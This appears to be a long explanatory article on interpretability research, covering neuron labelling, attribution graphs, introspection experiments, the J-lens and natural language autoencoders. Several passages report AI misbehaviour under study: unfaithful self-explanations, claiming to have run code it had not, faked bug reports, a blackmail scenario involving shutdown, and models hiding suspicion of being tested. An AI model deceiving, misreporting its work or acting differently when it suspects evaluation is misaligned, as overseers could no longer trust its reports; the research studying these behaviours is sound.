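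Other neurons seem to respond to a mixture only because the observer has missed what the inputs have in common. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that fired on "pr", on strings of apparently random characters and on some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the strings were web addresses encoded in Base64, and when he decoded them and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

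### From 1.7% to 90%

The claim that attracted the most attention came from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. They counted the two poles separately because neurons in modern language models can take large values of either sign, and the two may mean different things.

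News reports compared these figures with a 2023 result from OpenAI, where Cammarata then worked. GPT-4 was given passages of text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A second copy of GPT-4 used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The description's score was roughly the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues had located facts, and by the most generous measure about 1.7% counted as interpretable.

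The two percentages measure different things in different models. The 2023 score required a description that predicted activations token by token, while the audit tests whether the activations serve one main purpose. A neuron could easily pass the audit and fail the older test if GPT-4 described its single clear purpose badly or if the exact strength of its activations were hard to predict. GPT-2 XL is from 2019 and much smaller than Qwen3-32B. Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is good but partly overstated, says nobody has shown a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

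The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, took a random sample of 500 neurons, and now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The model is the same, so better tools and a different standard must account for the whole rise from 1.7% to 70%. That rise covers most of the distance to 90%, and it doesn't support the idea that neurons in modern models are far more likely to have one main meaning than those in old ones. It also doesn't show how much of the rise came from the tools and how much from the standard.

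The standard leaves much room for judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote. The result depends on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One of his tools classified this neuron as having unrelated functions, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it analysed only earlier text. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, at least when they fired strongly. He does not think a single score is very important, but says that early reviewers felt unanchored when the essay omitted one and that a rough number can be useful.

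Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The disagreement is partly about words, since Cammarata agrees that a neuron can have several related meanings but argues that why those meanings share a neuron matters more than how many there are. Mowshowitz quotes Evžen Wybitul as saying that people outside interpretability were awed by the essay, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, called it fine.

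Nanda also worries, the Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. This concern would remain even if everyone accepted the 90%. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with another neuron, and nobody could tell this from its label.

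### What happened when others counted

The technical paper that Goodfire had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), appeared on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers argue, more cautiously than the essay, that a neuron can have more than one meaning, but that its important activations should serve a few functions that a short description can cover.

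Tigges and colleagues first tested how much the weak activations matter by switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts for each token. The model's loss at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. This helps justify the essay's focus on strong activations, since the weak ones that make a neuron look untidy have little effect on the output.

For each of a neuron's strong activations, they next traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron in the appendix responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

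Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that made the neuron fire. This test is easy because the label "Colorado" separates passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron fires on only some of them. A harder test switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. The guessed values repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair, so the descriptions capture much of what the neurons contribute when they fire strongly.

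All of these results depend on the passages researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that interpretability was supposed to warn people about behaviour in new and unexpected situations, which a test set of ordinary text may not contain. The tornado mode is a harmless example of something a smaller sample could have missed.

The first independent replies have mostly concerned the claim about weak activations. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Goodfire's model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Goodfire had left untouched. When that expert's neurons are included, the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%. The group then asked how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's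 Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, explaining how the largest model chose one word would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. The group has announced a test of the 90% figure but has not yet reported results.

Other work supports the return to neurons and makes it less of a break with the past. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoders. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that superposition is real but happens in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer of a language model adds its results. The residual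 stream has to carry information between all the layers, so that information needs much more compression. She argues that superposition among the neurons as well would cause too much interference. If she is right, the pentagon is a reasonable picture of the residual stream, and the mistake was to apply it to neurons like 4e:55. Her argument rests on small artificial models and on counts of components in one decomposition method, so it remains a conjecture about large models.

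Most earlier work described a neuron by the text that makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and examines how a neuron affects the output through the fixed direction it adds to the residual stream when it fires. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, though the prompts otherwise have as little in common as cats and cars. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

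They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which fits the evidence from fact editing that a fact isn't stored in a single place. The neurons involved generally represented related concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on the kind of practical task that sparse autoencoders had done poorly on. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs steered models about as well as trained methods did. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

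## How Claude adds two numbers and how it says it does

A label for a neuron or a dictionary entry identifies one part of a computation, but it doesn't explain how the model combines the parts into an answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model does this on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. One of the prompts was the sum 36 + 59. Claude answered correctly, but when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools rather than the one they had found.

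### A network that stands in for the model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They thought neurons were too polysemantic to serve as the units of an explanation, so they trained a second network, with more readable units, to do the work of the model's feed-forward networks. It takes what enters a feed-forward network and predicts what comes out, so it replaces a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only rewrites an activation. Ameisen and colleagues note that the method also gives useful results with neurons, and Cammarata has since rejected the view that neurons are too polysemantic to use.

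Each feature in the substitute reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and all later ones. At the third layer, for example, the predicted output is:

*ŷ*₃ = *W*₁₃*a*₁ + *W*₂₃*a*₂ + *W*₃₃*a*₃

Here *a*₁ lists the strengths of the first layer's features, and the matrix *W*₁₃ holds what each of them adds at layer 3. The training loss is like a sparse autoencoder's, but it sums the errors over all layers, and its penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so training mostly limits how many features are active rather than how strong they are.

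The substitute is only a rough copy. The best one for a small 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as that model on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the model was more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction at every layer and token equal to the substitute's error there, and they hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. These changes force the substitute's output to match the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two networks take the same steps.

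Once attention is fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions. A feature contributes its strength multiplied by the weight connecting it to the receiving feature. Suppose "Texas" has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", and "say a capital" has strength 3 and a weight of 1. They contribute 2 and 3, and if a correction contributes −1, "say Austin" receives 4. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions, from the tokens of the prompt to the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of contributions. Pruning removes about nine in ten of the graph's nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. People then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

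### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, the computation splits into parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. In it, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. Another path computes the last digit exactly, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

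| | In the graph | In Claude's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5 | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 |
| Size | about 36 plus about 60 is about 92 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens |
| Answer | the number near 92 that ends in 5 | 95 |

The explanation is partly right, because Claude does seem to have memorised that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the carrying is invented. The schoolbook method needs the result from the ones column to work out the tens, while in the graph neither path depends on the other. Lindsey and colleagues also drew the graph for the question as asked in conversation, in case Claude used the schoolbook method only then, and they found the same features.

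The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and it learned to do arithmetic through weight adjustments that no one designed. Nothing in training made its explanations match its method. In terms of the capital city example, the model answers correctly and uses the information, but it can't report what it relied on.

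The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead, which fits because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

### Replacing Texas with California

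The paper's most complete test uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both a path through "Texas" features and a direct shortcut.

A graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model after fixing their feature labels and groups. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

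They then looked for features to replace "Texas", and found a group for California by running the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". When they switched off the Texas group in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California group, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the ROME edit of the Eiffel Tower's location, because the researchers supplied only the state and left the model to produce its capital. Some replacements that were not American states also worked, but they had to be activated more strongly.

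The California features may already make "Sacramento" more likely, so inserting them could supply the answer directly. Later work on similar prompts, described below, addresses this doubt.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples all come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs don't explain why attention moves information from one token to another, so a graph can show that something about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why. Nobody can interpret the corrections, so a graph that relies heavily on them explains little. The way the researchers carry out interventions guarantees some of the agreement between the interventions and the graphs, so they give most weight to changes in the model's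 answer.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

Claude gives a false account of its arithmetic, but models have done better at estimating how likely they are to be right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 answers it considers 80% likely to be right, about 80 are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues with showing in 2022 that the probabilities larger models give to their answers are reasonably well calibrated when the options come in the right format. Kadavath and colleagues also fine-tuned models to predict whether they would know an answer.

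A model can be calibrated without examining what it knows. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because it doesn't recognise the name. In the attribution graphs, the mechanism that detects whether a name is familiar appears to be separate from those that retrieve facts about the person. The model's "I don't know" is useful and usually right, but it is based on something like the familiarity of the name, not on a failed search for the fact.

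Binder and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour, and concluded that a model has privileged access to itself. Song and colleagues disputed this conclusion, arguing that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and that a model is most similar to itself.

### Asking a model whether it notices an injected thought

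To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is, so in experiments first published in 2025, Lindsey put a known state into the model. He recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, subtracted the average activations for other words, and treated the difference as a direction for that word's concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the direction in some trials but not others, and asked whether it noticed anything.

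*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a trial in which a direction for text in capital letters was injected into Claude Opus 4.1. The model reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. Across 50 randomly chosen words, it noticed and correctly identified the concept in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, each commercial Claude model tested gave no false alarms. That result is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%.

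A sceptic would say the model has just learned to talk this way. Its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and the prompt encourages a story about an injected one. Steering a model towards a concept makes it mention that concept anyway, as with the Golden Gate Bridge. A model steered towards "bread" might therefore say that it detects a thought about bread only because the sentence has to name something and steering makes "bread" the likely word.

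Lindsey designed the experiment around this objection. If he had asked what the model was thinking about, it could have begun "I am thinking about" and then followed the push to say "bread", without having recognised anything beforehand. He asked a yes-or-no question instead, and counted a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before it had named the concept. It couldn't have inferred the answer by reading its own words. He also tested several ways in which the injection could produce a "yes" by accident:

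- The injection might make the model say "yes" to anything. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no", and the model did not say "yes" more often.
- The model might claim a detection because that was its only chance to mention the word. He changed the prompt so that it could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.
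- Any disturbance might do. Random directions had to be much stronger to have an effect, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

These controls make it hard to explain the detections as learned speech alone, but they don't show that the model observes itself in any rich sense. Lindsey suggests that a mechanism for spotting activations that don't fit the context would be enough to produce them. He acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence that the model internally represents the thought as a thought. The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 trials looked like introspection.

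In another of his experiments, the model gave a true report and a false one in the same reply. He wrote the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model said it had meant the word and explained why it had thought of it. Injecting the concept after the word did not have this effect, so the model was checking something about its earlier state, but it made up the explanation.

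Later studies distinguish detecting an injected concept from identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment in large open models. The models could detect that something was odd even when they could not reliably tell what it was, and they often guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) also reports moderate detection and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. The effect was strongest when the model was playing the assistant role learned in its later training. Lindsey had likewise found no net success in models that had only learned to predict text. If models were merely repeating what people write about their thoughts, one might expect those models to show the effect too, although they would also be worse at following the instructions.

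### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 a larger group at Anthropic asked which parts of an activation a model can report at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a given word, either now or later. They measured how a small change to the residual stream *h* at one layer affects the last layer, at the same token and all later ones. The result for one prompt is a matrix of slopes, known as a Jacobian, and they averaged these matrices over 1,000 prompts to get *J*. The score for each word is then:

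scores = *W* · norm(*Jh*)

Here *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token, and norm is the usual rescaling before that step. A direction might lead to "spider" on one prompt only because of how that prompt ends, so the method averages over many prompts to leave the direction's general tendency to bring up the word. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. An activation's J-space component is the part that a few of these word directions can rebuild. About 25 word directions are active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in activations.

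When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens just before the answer, and swapping its direction for the "Rugby" direction made the model answer "Rugby". This result is not very surprising, because J-lens directions are chosen for their effect on the model's words. In a stronger test, the researchers split ordinary concept directions, found with Lindsey's method, into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, even though the J-space part made up only 6% to 7% of the typical direction's variance.

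They also used the lens to look for unspoken steps in reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the J-lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

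This repeats the Dallas experiment with a different tool, and it raises the same doubt, that the "spider" direction may have worked because it contained some of the answer, "8". If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should take effect at the same depth in the network as swapping "8" for "6". The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, so the model seems to have used the animal before it computed the number.

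Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lens with something closer to an ordinary probe for the unspoken step. Only 10% to 15% of the variance of such a probe's direction lay in the J-space, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28%, or 6% when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space. Most of what a probe can detect about "spider" therefore seems to play little part in this kind of reasoning.

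### Work that never reaches the words

Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Claude had information about the language in both cases, but it used the version in the J-space only to answer the question about authors.

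The researchers found an even clearer case in text with lines of a fixed width. Claude broke its lines in about the right place, so it was keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. A swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65, but a similar swap did not move the line breaks.

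Arithmetic may work in a similar way. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5, so the J-space can hold the results of steps. But it may not hold the working inside each step, such as the path that matches last digits. If it doesn't, Claude couldn't draw on that working when someone asked how it added 36 and 59, and it gave the schoolbook explanation because that was the most plausible. This is still a guess, because swapping number words often failed. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens reads them badly.

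Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token, across a wide range of layers, reduced Claude's accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Claude still did almost as well as before on multiple-choice tests and at judging whether a review was positive. Anthropic's summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" goes further than these results support. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when Claude could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them in its activations.

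The same removal made Claude describe its stream of consciousness in flat, mechanical language, and the change was just as clear when it described how another person felt on opening a letter. The J-space seems to support language about anyone's experience, so the change in Claude's descriptions of its own experience may not mean that they report something in the J-space. This fits the sceptical reading of such descriptions quite well.

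The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of how the brain makes information available for speech and reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and their questions partly shaped Gurnee and colleagues' paper during revision. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

The lens has limits that matter more for finding out what a model knows. It covers only concepts with single-token names, and it lists them without showing how they fit together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" is easy to interpret, but Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans" would be as ambiguous here as in any other list of active concepts. The researchers also warn that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour could leave no sign in the J-space, just as breaking lines leaves none. Their version of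 the injection experiment also tests less than Lindsey's. They began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, and the most likely next word was then "elephant". When they injected "lightning", the model named lightning instead. Because the researchers had written the claim of detection themselves, the experiment mainly shows where the name comes from, not whether the model noticed anything.

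### Training models to report on themselves

If ordinary training never rewards a model for describing itself accurately, a different kind of training might. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights to report injected concepts. The model then identified some concepts, such as "volcano", that had not appeared in the fine-tuning. A small model can therefore learn to report injected concepts, but this skill may not extend to its ordinary computations.

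Training a model's reports can also change the behaviour they describe. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on cases in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one. Its average score for dishonesty in reporting this fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fake as real. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in its J-space, and when the researchers removed 176 directions for such words, the score rose to 0.22. The model's reflections and its conduct evidently relied on some of the same mechanisms.

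That is a problem for anyone who wants an accurate report on an existing model, since the training may change the model being reported on. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a way to limit this problem. The researchers added a separate role, the observer, to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can draw on its activations, but answers questions about the assistant in the third person. Between rounds of observer training, the researchers trained the assistant back towards its original behaviour.

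The observer learned from questions with checkable answers. Some were about what the assistant would do next, which the researchers checked by sampling its replies. Others were about how its behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt. The observer answered with a probability, and its penalty was the squared difference between that probability and the true frequency. If it answered 0.7 and the assistant showed the behaviour 90% of the time, the penalty was (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. In one case, the assistant claimed to have run code that it had not run, and repeated the claim when asked. The observer correctly identified the claim as false.

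The tests covered flattery, lying under pressure, cheating on programming tasks and other behaviour that had not been part of the training. The measure was the chance that the observer rates a real case of the behaviour above a case without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
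| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

To test whether sharing weights with the assistant gives the observer privileged access, the researchers trained two larger models from other families on the observer's data. These scored only 0.684 and 0.647. Something other than a lack of access must have held them back, because an outside model with no such training scored 0.828 just by reading the transcript. The gap between 0.828 and the observer's 0.907 is probably a better guide to what the observer gains from sharing weights, though some of that gap may come from its training. When the methods could reason before answering, the observer did about as well as the outside model.

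This training rewards the observer for being right about what the assistant does, not how it does it. The observer could say that the assistant adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, or by combining a rough sum with an exact last digit. Both explanations predict the answer 95, so the training would give the observer no reason to prefer the true one unless the two methods make different mistakes.

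## Translating a model's internal states into English

The J-lens lists words that a model is ready to output, but people have to work out how the words fit together. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which presents a system, called a natural language autoencoder, that describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English. Its output looks more like the log of thoughts that Chalmers hoped for, since a sentence can state a whole proposition. The descriptions can be false, though, and most of the debate about the method is about how to tell when they are.

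### From an activation to a text and back

Nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions beside them, so researchers can't train a model to describe activations by showing it the right answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead reward descriptions that contain enough information to rebuild the activation. They make two copies of the model they want to study, which they call the target. Training repeats four steps:

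1. Run the target on some text and record an activation *h* at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. Scale it to length 1.
2. Give *h* to the first copy, the activation verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation, and *h* takes the place of the numbers that would normally stand for one token. The verbalizer writes a text *z*.
3. Give *z*, and nothing else, to the second copy, the activation reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It outputs a reconstruction *ĥ*.
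4. Adjust both copies to make the average error smaller:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement because it outputs words, which training can't adjust in small steps as it can numbers. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

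The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of *L* to the error from always guessing the average activation. If that error is 0.8 and the reconstructions have an *L* of 0.2, the fraction is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Perfect reconstruction would score 1.

This loss doesn't require the text to be English. Two copies of a language model could reduce it with gibberish that only they can decode, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on readable summaries. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce Opus's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically brings the fraction of variance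 explained to 0.3 or 0.4. The main training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while penalizing the verbalizer for drifting from its initial way of writing.

To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. None of this reduced the score by much, so the reconstructor seems to depend on the meaning of the text. The writing did get worse over training, however. The method also takes a lot of compute, because a verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. This makes it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

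### Asking a question or leaving it open

The main alternative is an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train one on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the target model received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the activation it is given, which provides unlimited training data because any text already contains the answers.

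One test of the oracles used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appears nowhere in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of three kinds of secret, oracles did at least as well as the best method that doesn't use the model's internal states, which was to have the model continue a sentence like "The secret is".

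An oracle lets a researcher ask directly about the property they care about, but the oracle can also use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles and found that rewording the question changed scores by as much as 10%. One oracle gave a made-up reason about brand names being easy to remember when asked to explain a model's answer to a question about electronic locks.

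A verbalizer isn't asked a specific question about the model's internal states, as an oracle is, so it is better evidence when a verbalizer mentions something unexpected. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the verbalizer's explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker before the prompt had reached its first plausible clue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, and they later found training data of this kind. Researchers using an oracle probably wouldn't have thought to ask whether the model believed the user was a native Russian speaker.

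### A planned rhyme and a rigged calculator

The 2025 work on attribution graphs found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the same opening line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The English explanation of the model's internal state at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

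To test whether the model was using this plan, they edited the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting the original's reconstruction from the edited one's gave a direction Δ, which they added to the activation at the line break:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the edit. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning, so the layer read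 in Opus may not be where its plan matters most.

Adding a direction that comes from the word "mouse" might make a model say "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. A line of code in the prompt rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for a random odd number, Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The model didn't mention the reward, but the explanations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference at a single token, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random direction. The edit added neither the word "odd" nor any number. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

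In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had made the tool return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the English explanations of its internal states, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that answer afterwards. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

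An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature on the tool's output for numbers ending in 92. The graph shows where the answer came from, but not whether "deception" was a good word for what the model represented when it answered.

### Whether Claude thinks it is being tested

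Anthropic tests its models for dangerous behaviour in simulations. In one, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Good behaviour in such a test is less reassuring if the model knows it is being tested. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it could also suspect one without saying so. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but an explanation of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

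Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned this observation into a measurement. They took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a second model check whether the explanation referred to a test or benchmark. They flagged a transcript if at least one explanation did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the second model on 97% of them.

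Nobody can observe what the model believes about being tested, so the researchers varied things that should affect that belief and checked whether the measurement changed accordingly.

- **Tests against real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary transcripts. Of 50 internal coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never once mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, against less than 1% for conversations on claude.ai.
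- **Steering.** They computed a direction from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding the direction raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like real requests. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

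The percentages mean little on their own, because a transcript is flagged if any one of its 50 explanations mentions a test. If mentions fall at random, only about 0.6% of explanations need to mention a test to produce a rate of 26%. The researchers say the measure is suitable for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly a model believes something. It can also miss beliefs that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the measure flagged, apparently because 50 tokens from a reply of several thousand seldom include the passage where the suspicion appears.

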